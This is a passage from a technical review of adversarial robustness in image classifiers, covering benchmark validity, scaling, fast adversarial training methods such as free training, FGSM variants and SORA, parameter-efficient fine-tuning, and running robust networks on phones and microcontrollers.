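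An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters chose the original label, or if one chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were not. For 39% of the invalid images, most raters gave the same wrong answer as the network. A horse, for example, might now look like a dog. The other invalid images didn't clearly show anything.

Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. These images account for 7.3 of its 26.3 points of error, so a little over a quarter of the error is due to the benchmark rather than the network. The other 19 points come from images that people could still recognise. The benchmark's share is likely to grow as networks improve, because earlier research found that attacks on more robust networks fool people more easily.

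The count of 727 is rough. The raters were members of the team and worked from 32×32-pixel thumbnails. The rule covers only the attacked versions, so some of the 727 may have been unrecognisable before the attack. But two raters can both guess correctly by luck, especially when an image looks like a mixture of two animals, so some invalid images probably passed as valid. A larger study with outside raters could easily produce a higher or lower count.

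Bartoldson and colleagues also estimate that people would score 90.46% on the whole attacked test set. This is close to the predicted plateau of 89.8% but doesn't confirm it, because the two numbers measure different things. The plateau is for networks facing attacks designed against them, while the people faced attacks designed against a network. Nobody can compute a person's gradients to design an equivalent attack on people, and the researchers acknowledge that such an attack might do more damage. The estimate also assumes that people would correctly classify every image that the network did.

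### Where the records stand

The CIFAR-10 record on RobustBench, which Croce and colleagues maintain, dates from 2024. The 366-million-parameter network holds it with 73.71% accuracy under attack, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked that network first in June 2026. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) instead puts first a network of the same design with an added step, MeanSparse, which filters its internal features after training. He lists it at 75.28%, while RobustBench lists it at 73.10%. An attack stronger than AutoAttack probably explains the difference, because RobustBench aims to publish the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved.

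Bunzel's top entry for ImageNet is Swin-L, a vision transformer with about 197 million parameters, which also uses MeanSparse. Its robust accuracy is 62.12% at the usual budget of 4/255, and its clean accuracy is 78.80%. The robust figure may be too high for the same reason. Bunzel reports that in July 2026 the newest network on the leaderboard still dated from 2024. Progress may have stalled, or researchers may have stopped submitting their networks.

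The leaderboard also includes three research projects that each trained a small and a large WideResNet, which helps separate the effect of size from that of everything else.

| Project | 36 million parameters | 266 million parameters | Gain from size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, with extra images | 62.76% | 65.87% | 3.1 points |
| 2021, with generated images | 63.38% | 66.10% | 2.7 points |
| 2023, with a better generator | 67.31% | 70.69% | 3.4 points |

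Making the network 7.4 times as large added about 3 points of robustness each time. Better data and training added more than that between 2020 and 2023 at the same network size. By 2023 the small network was more robust than the large one had been in 2021. Better data and training also don't increase the cost of a query, whereas a larger network does.

Clean accuracy has improved as well. The small network from 2023 classifies 92.44% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 96.0% for an ordinary network of the same design. That gap of 3.6 points is less than half the 8 points that Mądry and colleagues lost in 2017. The gap is larger on ImageNet, where Bunzel finds that robust networks average 8.5 points below ordinary networks of the same design.

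### A network with a billion parameters

None of these record-holding models has more than 400 million parameters. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), Wang, Li and colleagues adversarially trained a vision transformer with about a billion parameters, using a web dataset of more than a billion images. They reported beating the previous ImageNet record under AutoAttack by 11.4 points, raising robust accuracy from roughly 60% to 71%.

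With an exponent of 0.01, a gain that large would take tens of millions of times as much compute. The exponent from CIFAR-10 therefore seems a poor guide to ImageNet, where there was more room for improvement and far more real data to add. The result can't show how much of the gain came from the larger network, because the data grew too. It also doesn't test Bubeck and Sellke's prediction that good robust ImageNet networks need 10 to 100 billion parameters, since even this network is only a tenth of the low end of that range.

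### The "exponential misalignment" explanation

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation of why robustness remains so hard to achieve. They consider the set of all possible images that a network confidently assigns to a class, which they call the network's perceptual manifold for that class. For the class "cat", this set contains photographs of cats, but also a huge number of images that look like random noise to a person.

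To sample the set, they start from random noise and repeatedly change the pixels to raise the network's probability for "cat", until it passes 90%. They then measure in how many independent directions the samples vary. One of their two measures is the participation ratio,

$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along the $j$-th principal direction. If all the variance lies along one direction, $d$ is 1. If it is spread equally over all 3,072 directions in a CIFAR-10 image, $d$ is 3,072.

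Real CIFAR-10 photographs of one class have a participation ratio of about 10. The set for an ordinary WideResNet has a ratio of about 3,060, so it extends in nearly every possible direction. On ImageNet, the ratio is about 20 for photographs and over 130,000 for an ordinary ResNet-50, out of a possible 150,528. A set's volume typically grows exponentially with its dimension, hence the name.

A set with so many dimensions lies close to almost every point in the space. Salvatore and colleagues work this out for a simplified case, in which the set is an ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions in a space of $D$, and both its centre and the starting image are random. Each direction in which the ellipsoid doesn't extend adds 1/6 to the expected squared distance between the ellipsoid and the image, for a total of $(D-d)/6$. For CIFAR-10, this part of the distance is about 510 when $d$ is 10 but only 2 when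 $d$ is 3,060. A second part depends on how wide the ellipsoid is. An attacker who changes every value by 8/255 moves the image by a squared distance of about 3. So it is plausible that an attacker could reach an ordinary network's "cat" region from almost any picture.

They then measured 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robustness. The more robust networks had sets with fewer dimensions, down to a participation ratio of about 250 for the best, which is still about 25 times the ratio for photographs. In a few classes where the ratio fell to between 80 and 140, the samples from one of the most robust networks began to look like horses, dogs and deer.

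Robustness clearly correlates with lower dimension, but the cause is less clear. Robust networks are less confident in general, giving correctly classified test images a probability of only 60% to 70%. A fixed threshold of 90% may therefore pick out a narrower and more extreme set of inputs in a robust network than in an ordinary one. Robustness could also cause the dimensions to shrink. If no small change to an image of a dog can make the network classify it as a cat, the "cat" region can't come close to every dog image, so robustness itself would entail some shrinkage. Salvatore and colleagues present lower dimension as a likely prerequisite for robustness, but none of the networks was trained to lower it, so the experiments don't show that lowering it directly would help.

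The study doesn't relate dimension to compute or to the number of parameters. Its results do suggest that size isn't the main factor, because two networks with the same 36-million-parameter design have very different dimensions. The one with ordinary training has a participation ratio of about 3,060. The other, adversarially trained with extra data to a robust accuracy of 60.04%, has ratios about a tenth as large, 307 for dogs and 289 for horses. It isn't known whether more compute would close the remaining gap. Researchers could start to find out by measuring the dimension in the networks that Bartoldson and colleagues trained at different sizes and on different amounts of data.

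## Can adversarial training be made cheaper without losing the robustness?

Ten-step PGD training needs computation equal to 23 forward passes for each image, and the attack accounts for 20 of them. Researchers have therefore mainly tried to reduce the attack's computation, by combining its passes with those of the weight update, using a single step, or leaving the attack out for part of the training. On CIFAR-10, the better one-step methods need between a fifth and a quarter of the computation and lose two or three points of robust accuracy, but they can lose far more on less familiar data.

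### Free adversarial training

Extending the backward pass of a weight update to the pixels adds very little computation and also gives the gradient that an attacker needs. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, use one backward pass for both jobs:

1. Take a batch of images and add the current perturbation.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass to get the gradients for the weights and for the pixels.
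3. Move the weights against their gradient. Move the perturbation by the whole budget along the sign of its own gradient, then clip it to the budget.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the batch has had $m$ updates, then take the next batch and start it with the perturbation left over from this one.

Each update takes about as much computation as three forward passes, the same as in ordinary training. The method trains on each minibatch $m$ times in a row because one pass supplies only one attack step, and it divides the number of epochs by $m$ to keep the total number of updates unchanged.

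The attack is weaker than PGD in two ways. Training updates the weights and the pixels at the same time, so each attack step follows the gradient of a network that has just changed. The first update on a new batch also uses a perturbation made for other images.

This hardly mattered in the original experiments. With eight repeats, a WideResNet took 785 minutes to train on CIFAR-10, compared with 780 minutes for ordinary training and 5,418 minutes (nearly four days) for seven-step PGD training. The network trained with the free method scored 46.8% under a 20-step PGD attack and 86.0% on clean images, while the PGD-trained network scored 45.8% and 87.3%. The number of repeats also changes the balance between the two accuracies. With two repeats, the network scored only 33.9% under attack but 91.5% on clean images. On ImageNet, Shafahi and colleagues needed two days on four P100 GPUs to reach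 40% accuracy under PGD attack.

A later comparison is less favourable to free training. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) retrained many published methods on PreActResNet-18, a much smaller network than a WideResNet, and tested them with AutoAttack. Free training scored 42.2% on CIFAR-10 and ten-step PGD training scored 46.2%. Each update in free training takes little compute, but the method needs more updates. In this comparison it went through the data 10 times with eight repeats, or 240 forward passes per training image. The one-step methods went through the data 30 times at five passes each, or 150 passes per image.

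### One step from a random start

*Fast Is Better Than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) returned to FGSM training, which Mądry and colleagues had found useless against PGD, and added a random starting point. Each pixel value first moves by a random amount within the budget, then by 10/255 along the sign of the gradient, and the program clips the total change to 8/255. Each update takes five forward passes instead of 23.

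"Fast is better than free" reported 45% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 after six minutes of training, and 43% on ImageNet at a budget of 2/255 after 12 hours. Free training had taken 10 and 50 hours to reach the same levels. Fewer passes can't explain this saving, since free training needs only three passes per update. Most of it came from standard ways of speeding up any training run, which also speed up PGD training.

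The random start only sometimes prevents the failure that had made FGSM training useless. Teymourian and colleagues ran the method three times on each of several networks. With PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it reached 42.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. With ResNet-18, the average was 14.2% and the standard deviation 20.0, consistent with one run at about 42% and two at zero. Accuracy was zero with WideResNet-28, and also with PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-100.

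### Catastrophic overfitting

This sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks is catastrophic overfitting. It develops in stages:

1. Early in training, the loss rises almost in a straight line from the clean image to the attacked one. FGSM and PGD find similar perturbations, so accuracy is similar under both.
2. FGSM always moves each pixel value by the full 8 levels, so training measures the loss only at that distance. The network can lower it there by bending the loss surface. The loss still rises near the clean image, but it now peaks partway and comes down again.
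3. A full FGSM step overshoots the peak. The altered image may even have a lower loss than the clean one, in which case it no longer works as an attack.
4. Training on these harmless images reinforces the bend. Robustness to PGD usually disappears within an epoch, and across the whole dataset.

Suppose the loss along the attack direction follows a parabola that peaks 3 levels from the clean image. It returns to its starting value at 6 levels and is below it at 8. FGSM jumps straight to 8 and finds an image that the network classifies more confidently than the original. PGD moves 2 levels at a time, first to 2, then to 4, where the slope has reversed, and then back to 2. It therefore stays near the peak, where the loss is high enough for the network to get the image wrong. As a result, accuracy under FGSM rises while accuracy under PGD falls to almost zero.

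Teymourian and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks. They trained a network with plain FGSM at 8/255 and attacked it with FGSM at other budgets. Its accuracy was 38.2% at 3/255, 91.3% at 5/255 and 58.1% at 9/255. Networks trained this way averaged 83.8% on clean images, so the attack at 5/255 seems to have made the network more accurate. PGD reduced accuracy to below 0.2% at all three budgets. The researchers call this epsilon overfitting, because the network has learned to resist particular step lengths.

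A random start helps by varying the length of the perturbation. If the gradient points upwards, plain FGSM always raises a pixel value by 8 levels. The method of Wong and colleagues takes a step of 10 from a random start and clips the total to 8, so a value that starts at +3 ends at +8, while one that starts at −6 ends at +4. The variety is limited, because about 62% of values still end at exactly +8 and the rest end between +2 and +8. N-FGSM, a 2022 variant, doubles the range of the noise to 16 levels in either direction, takes a step of 8 and doesn't clip the total, so its values end anywhere between −8 and +24.

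The standard way to detect the collapse is to run PGD on held-out images during training and look for a gap between accuracy under PGD and under FGSM. Running ten-step PGD on 1,000 images after every epoch adds about 8% to the computation for one-step training. But by the time a gap appears in this check, most one-step methods can no longer recover, and the developer has to go back to an earlier version of the network.

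Keeping the best version of the network from a training run preserves some of the robustness. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) retrained more than twenty methods with shared code and settings, and kept the version from each run that did best under PGD on held-out images. Plain FGSM training scored 37.3% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, whereas it scored zero in the comparison by Teymourian and colleagues. The saved network is still weak, probably because its useful training ended early.

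### SORA: measuring the bend

Teymourian and colleagues looked for a warning that costs almost nothing. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels at the starting point, and $g'$ the same gradient at the attacked point. Their measure, PertAlign, is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{PertAlign} = \frac{g^\top g'}{\|g\|\,\|g'\|}$$

It is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. One-step training already computes $g$ to make the attack, and it can get $g'$ by extending the weight update's backward pass to the pixels, as free training does.

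In one FGSM run on CIFAR-10, PertAlign began to drop at around batch 3,775, about an eighth of an epoch before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated at around batch 3,825. An older measure, GradAlign, which compares the gradients at an image and at a random point nearby, dropped at the same time but needs extra passes. A developer could switch to PGD for a while when PertAlign starts to drop. Watching for that drop would take less compute than repeatedly checking PGD accuracy.

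The training method, SORA, uses the same two gradients to choose the step size. The cosine alone isn't enough for this, because for small steps it mainly registers sideways changes in the gradient's direction. SORA needs to know how quickly the loss flattens along the attack. With $p = \operatorname{sign}(g)$ as the attack direction, the slope is $p^\top g = \|g\|_1$ at the start and $p^\top g'$ at the attacked point. Their ratio is

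$$r = \frac{p^\top g'}{\|g\|_1}.$$

If the loss along this direction is a parabola, the slope changes at a constant rate, so a step of size $\alpha$ that reduces the slope to $r$ times its original value implies a peak at

$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha}{1-r}.$$

In the example with a peak at 3 levels, a step of 8 gives a slope ratio of $r = 1 - 8/3 \approx -1.67$, and the formula gives $8/2.67 \approx 3$. If $r$ is 1 or more, the loss isn't flattening and the method takes the largest allowed step.

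The working version replaces $\alpha$ in the derivation's numerator with a constant, 0.02, so the result is no longer the exact peak even for a parabola. It smooths $r$ over many batches and uses the smoothed value for the next batch, on the assumption that the bend affects all images alike. It caps $\alpha^*$ at twice the budget, then moves each pixel value by a random amount between zero and $\alpha^*$. With a budget of 8/255, $\alpha^*$ stays at its cap while the smoothed ratio is above about 0.68, and falls to about 5/255 at a ratio of zero.

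### SORA against PGD training

The table gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, averaged over three runs. PathMNIST is a set of small medical images of tissue.

| Dataset and network | N-FGSM | SORA | PGD, 2 steps | PGD, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | 79.1% / 44.0% | 79.9% / 43.8% | 83.8% / 42.3% | 79.4% / 46.2% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | 82.5% / 45.3% | 83.4% / 45.0% | 87.3% / 42.7% | 83.3% / 47.2% |
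| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-18 | 53.4% / 21.8% | 54.7% / 21.6% | 58.7% / 20.7% | 53.6% / 22.9% |
| PathMNIST, PreActResNet-18 | 74.9% / 1.9% | 84.9% / 35.5% | 83.5% / 40.8% | 77.6% / 50.7% |
| Forward passes per image | 5 | 5 | 7 | 23 |

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, SORA is 1 to 2 points less robust than ten-step PGD training and needs less than a quarter of the passes. N-FGSM does equally well there, most likely because the two methods change pixels by similar amounts. On CIFAR-10, SORA's step stays at its cap almost throughout training, so the adaptive part of the method contributes almost nothing. Its random start of up to 8 levels plus a step of up to 16 changes a pixel value by −8 to +24, with an average of +8, and N-FGSM's changes have the same range and average.

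On PathMNIST, where N-FGSM collapses, removing the step-size rule cut SORA's accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%. Removing the random sampling of steps barely changed accuracy (45.4%), although variety is central to the epsilon-overfitting explanation.

SORA prevents the collapse but is still less robust than PGD training. On PathMNIST, it trails ten-step PGD by 15 points. Two-step PGD, which needs two more forward passes per image than SORA, also beats it on all five networks tested there, by 3 to 9 points on the four convolutional networks and by 17 on a small vision transformer. A developer with unfamiliar data might reasonably choose two-step PGD over a more elaborate one-step method.

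In Teymourian and colleagues' own tables, SORA sometimes falls short of the best results, though they describe it as the only fast method that consistently matches or beats them. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, SORA scored 14.3% under attack with WideResNet-28 while N-FGSM scored 16.6%, though SORA's clean accuracy was 6 points higher. On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet, SORA beat N-FGSM by 3 points under attack and 8 on clean images, but in a single run.

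The nearest guide to SORA's training time is N-FGSM, which needs the same passes. Pan and Yao trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs in 32 minutes with N-FGSM and 117 minutes with PGD, so N-FGSM was about 3.6 times as fast.

Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training, but this depends on which PGD figure one uses. Their PGD network scored 44.3% under AutoAttack without weight averaging and 50.5% with it. The second figure is the fair comparison because the one-step methods all used weight averaging. The best of them, NuAT, reached 50.1% in 49 minutes, but it fell to 14.4% on CIFAR-100, where PGD with averaging scored 26.9%. A method called LIET came within half a point of PGD on both datasets and slightly beat it on TinyImageNet, in well under half the time. Pan and Yao helped to design LIET, so an independent test would be useful.

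All these tests used fairly small networks and no extra data. The current CIFAR-10 robustness record relies on ten-step attacks and hundreds of millions of generated images, and the tests don't show whether one-step training would still work at that scale.

### Do fast methods hide the cost of tuning?

Teymourian and colleagues also argue that many earlier fast methods need so much tuning that they are no longer fast. A developer who needs five one-step runs to find good settings uses 25 forward passes per image, more than a single ten-step PGD run would take.

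To test this criticism, they tried a range of settings for several older methods on PathMNIST. Training with GradAlign as a penalty never exceeded 8.7% accuracy under ten-step PGD at any of the five strengths they tried. Halving N-FGSM's step size raised its accuracy from 18.8% to 37.1%, but the same change lowered its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 48.7% to 39.8%. For ELLE, which penalises curvature in the loss, the best setting for PathMNIST was 16 times the best one for CIFAR-10. AAER produced a network that gave every image the same label in six of ten settings.

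This is good evidence that the published settings don't transfer to every dataset, but not that the methods needed a lot of compute on the datasets they were designed for. N-FGSM's default settings worked on every convolutional network that Teymourian and colleagues tested with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

SORA's designers tried 27 combinations of settings on PathMNIST and used that dataset to choose two of the method's three parameters. The 27 runs took about as many passes as six ten-step PGD runs of the same length. SORA's accuracy on PathMNIST ranged from 19.9% to 46.9% depending on the settings, so part of its advantage over untuned rivals there comes from tuning.

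A developer who adopts SORA can use its chosen values without repeating the search, provided those values work on new data. The fairest test is on datasets that weren't used to choose them. SORA didn't collapse on ImageNet-100 or on TissueMNIST, another medical dataset, but on TissueMNIST it was slightly less robust than N-FGSM with its default settings. For a new product, it would be sensible to plan at least one PGD run as a check.

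### Starting from an ordinary network

Another way to save attack passes is to train normally at first and add the attack later. In *Improving the Affordability of Robustness Training for DNNs*, Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020) argue that the early phase of adversarial training is redundant. They report that replacing it with ordinary training speeds up the full training run by a factor of up to 2.5, with no loss of clean or robust accuracy.

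With ten-step PGD, making half the updates ordinary reduces the average computation per update from the equivalent of 23 forward passes to 13. Reducing computation 2.5-fold requires an average of about 9, so nearly 70% of the updates must be ordinary. This approach avoids the main cause of catastrophic overfitting because it keeps the multi-step attack for the final phase, but it adds a setting for when to switch to adversarial updates.

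Adversarial fine-tuning starts from a network that somebody else has already trained. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* used ViT-B, a vision transformer with 85 million parameters, pretrained on ImageNet without adversarial examples. Adapted to CIFAR-10, the ordinary network classified 96.3% of clean images correctly and none under AutoAttack. Forty epochs of adversarial fine-tuning took just under five hours on one RTX 4090 and brought accuracy to 85.0% on clean images and 41.2% under AutoAttack.

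Starting from a pretrained model seems to help vision transformers a great deal. ViT-S, a smaller version, reached 40.5% under AutoAttack after the same fine-tuning. When Teymourian and colleagues trained a ViT-Small on CIFAR-10 from scratch with two-step PGD, it reached only 22.2%. The attacks and schedules differed, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain an 18-point gap.

Fine-tuning doesn't reduce the computation per update, however, because every image still needs the full attack. The saving depends on how much less adversarial training the pretrained network needs. Forty epochs is more than the 30 that Teymourian and colleagues used to train PreActResNet-18 from scratch, which ended up 5 points more robust. The saving is much clearer when the original training was very long and the fine-tuning short, as with the speech recognisers of Nafez and colleagues.

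### Updating only a few weights

Fine-tuning a large network also takes memory. Besides the weights, the program stores a gradient for each weight it updates, and usually one or two more numbers for the optimiser. Freezing most of the weights removes most of this extra storage. The usual method, LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices.

SAFT, the method proposed in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, instead updates a few of the original weights. It first adds up the size of each weight's gradient over one epoch of adversarial training. It then selects the 5% of weights with the largest totals, considering only the transformer's main matrices, and freezes everything else. In ViT-B, the top 5% of weights account for 67.7% of the total gradient.

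| Fine-tuning of ViT-B on CIFAR-10 | Weights trained | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Peak memory | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 85.2 million | 85.0% | 41.2% | 6.55 GiB | 1.118 s |
| LoRA | 4.7 million | 79.5% | 38.6% | 6.13 GiB | 1.629 s |
| SAFT | 3.1 million | 82.6% | 41.6% | 5.58 GiB | 1.114 s |

SAFT reduced peak memory by 15% but left the time per step unchanged, because the attack still needs all its passes and the backward pass still computes every gradient. The epoch used to select the weights adds about seven minutes to a run of nearly five hours. That epoch also keeps a running total for each candidate weight, so it may need nearly as much memory as full fine-tuning. If so, a developer couldn't run the whole job on a smaller GPU.

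The choice of weights matters more than their number. Training a random 5% of the weights gave 11.9% accuracy under 20-step PGD, training the 5% with the largest gradients on clean images gave 25.4%, and SAFT gave 44.4%. On ViT-B, SAFT was slightly more robust than full fine-tuning, perhaps because it is less prone to robust overfitting. On two other transformers, it was 2 to 3 points less robust than full fine-tuning under AutoAttack and about 5 points less accurate on clean images. On TinyImageNet, accuracy under AutoAttack was 4.9% for LoRA, 14.3% for SAFT and 14.9% for full fine-tuning.

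The memory saving should matter more for larger networks. SAFT's designers calculate a saving of 4.5 GiB for ViT-H, the largest version they consider, when it is trained with Adam, a common optimiser that stores two extra numbers per weight. The finished network is the same size and needs the same compute per query as before.

### Storing protection in the network

Wen and colleagues proposed a defence that doesn't require making adversarial examples. Their beneficial perturbation network adds biasing units to an ordinary network. During training, it reuses gradients already computed for the weight update to take a step that lowers the loss, whereas an attack would raise it. The biasing units store the result, which is meant to counteract future attacks. Wen and colleagues report that this takes little more computation than ordinary training, reduces clean accuracy less than adversarial training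 does, and protects against PGD even when training used only FGSM gradients.

This defence may not work well, because its stored values are the same for every image, whereas an attacker chooses a different perturbation for each one. An attacker who knows the network can also include the biasing units when computing the gradient. The main evidence is accuracy under FGSM and PGD, standard attacks that were not designed to defeat this defence. Athalye and colleagues broke several defences that had looked strong under such attacks, so this one needs testing against an adaptive attack and AutoAttack before anyone relies on it.

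### The methods compared

The table below gives the compute per weight update as a multiple of that for ordinary training. Robust accuracy is accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with perturbations of up to 8/255. The results come from Teymourian and colleagues' experiments with PreActResNet-18 unless the table names another network.

| Method | Relative cost | Robust accuracy | Known failure or limit |
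|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 7.7 | 46.2% | Slow; robust overfitting in long runs |
| PGD, 2 steps | 2.3 | 42.3% | 10 points below 10-step PGD on PathMNIST |
| Free training, 8 repeats | 1 | 42.2% | Needs more updates |
| FGSM | 1.7 | 0% | Catastrophic overfitting |
| FGSM with random start | 1.7 | 42.5% | Collapses on some other networks and datasets |
| N-FGSM | 1.7 | 44.0% | Collapses on PathMNIST |
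| SORA | 1.7 | 43.8% | 15 points below 10-step PGD on PathMNIST |
| Delayed adversarial training | About 3 on average, at best | Reported as equal to PGD | Developer must choose when to switch |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | Same as PGD | 41.2% (ViT-B) | Saves time only if it needs fewer epochs |
| SAFT | Same as PGD | 41.6% (ViT-B) | Saves memory but not time |
| Beneficial perturbation network | About 1 | No comparable figure | Unproven against adaptive attacks |

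## Can a robust network be stored and run on a phone or an embedded device?

Adversarial training alone doesn't make a network harder to fit on a device. Costa and Pinto (2024), in *David and Goliath*, tested six defences on networks built for microcontrollers, the small, cheap chips inside sensors and appliances. They found the training-based defences easy to port because they need no extra computation when the device classifies an image. The extra storage and computation come from the larger networks that developers choose to get more robustness from the training.

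The table compares the smallest and largest WideResNets that Debenedetti and colleagues tested. The first number in each name is the number of layers and the second is the width. The storage and arithmetic figures are calculated from each network's design, but the times and energies are rough estimates. They assume a phone that sustains a trillion FLOPs per second at 3 watts and a microcontroller that sustains 400 million per second at 0.1 watts. Energy per image is the time taken multiplied by the average power, as the survey *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (2025) defines it.

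| | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 36 million | 266 million |
| Storage at 4 bytes per parameter | 144 MB | 1.06 GB |
| Storage at 1 byte per parameter | 36 MB | 266 MB |
| Arithmetic per image | 10.5 GFLOPs | 77.6 GFLOPs |
| Assumed phone | 0.01 s, 0.03 J | 0.08 s, 0.23 J |
| Assumed microcontroller | 26 s, 2.6 J | 194 s, 19 J |

A phone with 8 GB of memory can hold either network, though the larger one would take up an eighth of that memory. Both are fast enough for single pictures, and a 15 watt-hour battery holds enough energy to process more than 200,000 images even with the larger network. For video at 30 frames a second, the smaller network would use about a third of the assumed phone's computing speed, while the larger one would need more than twice the speed available.

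Some networks for full-size photographs, such as ResNet-50, need no more arithmetic than these thumbnail classifiers. The most robust ImageNet network on Bunzel's list would take up nearly 800 MB at four bytes per parameter.

Microcontrollers have much less memory than phones. *Tiny Machine Learning* (2024) describes tests on two of them. One has 1 MB of flash, the permanent storage that holds the network, and 256 kB of SRAM, the working memory. The other has 2 MB of flash and 512 kB of SRAM. Even at one byte per parameter, WideResNet-28-10 would need 18 times the larger chip's flash.

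Working memory (SRAM) is a separate limit from storage (flash), because a chip also has to hold the values that pass between layers. *MicroNets* (2020) gives the example of ProxylessNAS, a compact network that easily fits in the flash of the smallest microcontroller tested but needs the SRAM of the largest. In WideResNet-28-10, a layer in the first stage outputs 160 grids of 32×32 values, or 164 kB at one byte each. Its input is usually the same size, so a straightforward program needs 328 kB for that layer, more than the smallest chip has.

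### Training once against running many times

The larger WideResNet needs 67.1 GFLOPs more than the smaller one for every image. A training run of $10^{21}$ FLOPs therefore takes as much arithmetic as the extra work on

$$\frac{10^{21}}{67.1 \times 10^{9}} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{10}$$

images, or about 15 billion. An app with 10 million users who each classify four photos a day gets there in about a year. With 10,000 users, it would take a thousand years. Video gets there much sooner, since a camera that classifies 30 frames a second produces 2.6 million images a day, so 5,700 such cameras would pass the break-even point in a day.

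Ten-step TRADES takes 27 forward passes per training image, so running a network uses as much arithmetic as training it once the network has processed 27 times as many queries as training images, whatever its size. That is 135 million queries for a training run on 5 million images, and 13.5 billion for the record run on 500 million.

The developer pays for training, but if the network runs on a phone, the phone's owner supplies the memory and battery power. The developer may therefore have too little reason to spend more on training to ship a smaller network, even when this would reduce total computation.

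### A smaller network trained on more images

Bartoldson and colleagues used their scaling law to calculate how much extra training a smaller network needs to reach the same loss as a larger one. At the best split of compute, the law's size term and data term are nearly equal. Halving the network raises the size term by a factor of $2^{0.24} \approx 1.18$, so the data term has to fall by about 17% to compensate, which takes 2.3 times as many images. Training half the parameters on 2.3 times the images takes 1.14 times the compute, close to the roughly 10% extra that Bartoldson and colleagues report.

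The price rises quickly after that, as the same formula shows.

| Size relative to the compute-optimal network | Training images | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2.3 times | 1.14 times |
| 1/4 | 8 times | 2 times |
| 1/10 | about 200 times | about 20 times |
| below about 1/20 | no number is enough | – |

The last row follows because unlimited images can at best reduce the data term to zero, and below about a twentieth of the optimal size, the size term rises by more than the whole data term. The real limit may be at a larger size, since the formula probably overestimates how well very small networks perform.

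Some of the saving can come without losing robustness, because the previous record-holder was larger than it needed to be. Bartoldson and colleagues beat it with a 79-million-parameter network that took the same compute to train and needs about 23 GFLOPs per image instead of 77.6. Their network would take up 316 MB on a phone at four bytes per parameter, or 79 MB at one byte.

The RobustBench rankings listed in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* also show that size alone doesn't determine robustness. On CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-28-10 ranks ninth, while one of the WideResNet-70-16 entries, which has over seven times as many parameters, ranks 43rd.

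### Removing weights

Pruning sets most of a trained network's weights to zero so that the device doesn't have to store them. The simplest rule removes the smallest weights, but a small weight may matter more to robustness than to clean accuracy. Robust pruning methods therefore choose which weights to remove by their effect on the loss under attack. R-ADMM, an early method from Ye and colleagues in 2019, builds on an optimisation technique that alternates between training the weights and pulling them towards a version in which most are zero.

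HYDRA, from 2020, instead learns which weights to keep. Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *S2AP*, describe the procedure that it shares with HARP, a later method:

1. Train a full-size network adversarially.
2. Give every weight a score, initially proportional to the weight's size, and freeze the weights.
3. Attack the network using only the weights with the highest scores, for example the top 10%.
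4. Adjust the scores to reduce the loss on the attacked images, and repeat from step 3 with the new top 10%.
5. Delete the weights outside the final selection and train the rest adversarially for a while longer.

In step 4, each weight is either kept or removed, so a tiny change in its score usually changes nothing and the gradient is zero. The program gets around this by treating the choice as if it were the score itself when it computes gradients. HARP also learns how many weights to remove from each layer.

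Small changes in the scores can still swap many weights at once. Piras and colleagues propose an addition, S2AP, that first shifts the scores slightly in the direction that increases the loss, then computes the update at that point. This favours selections of weights that remain good when the scores change slightly. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at a perturbation budget of 8/255, which is twice the usual budget for ImageNet.

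| Weights removed | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, HYDRA | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, HARP | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, HARP with S2AP | ResNet-50 on ImageNet, HARP with S2AP (clean / robust) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 47.6% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 62.4% / 34.6% |
| 90% | 46.8% | 49.5% | 50.3% | 55.0% / 25.6% |
| 95% | 43.0% | 48.3% | 49.5% | 43.9% / 22.1% |
| 99% | 36.1% | 42.2% | 43.0% | 34.2% / 15.8% |

On CIFAR-10, HARP loses almost no robust accuracy when pruning rises from 80% to 95%, but the loss is serious between 95% and 99%. On ImageNet, it already loses 9 points between 80% and 90%. *Two is Better than One* (2025) concludes that R-ADMM, HYDRA and HARP all fail to keep their robustness at high sparsity and struggle against adaptive attacks. The table supports the claim about sparsity for ImageNet, but for CIFAR-10 it does so mainly at 99%.

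S2AP itself adds about a point in most of these rows. A gain that small could come partly from tuning, since Piras and colleagues chose the method's main setting by the robust accuracy it gave. They also pruned a vision transformer, but removed a smaller share of its weights. With HYDRA, removing 20% of the weights left 26.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and removing 40% left 25.3%.

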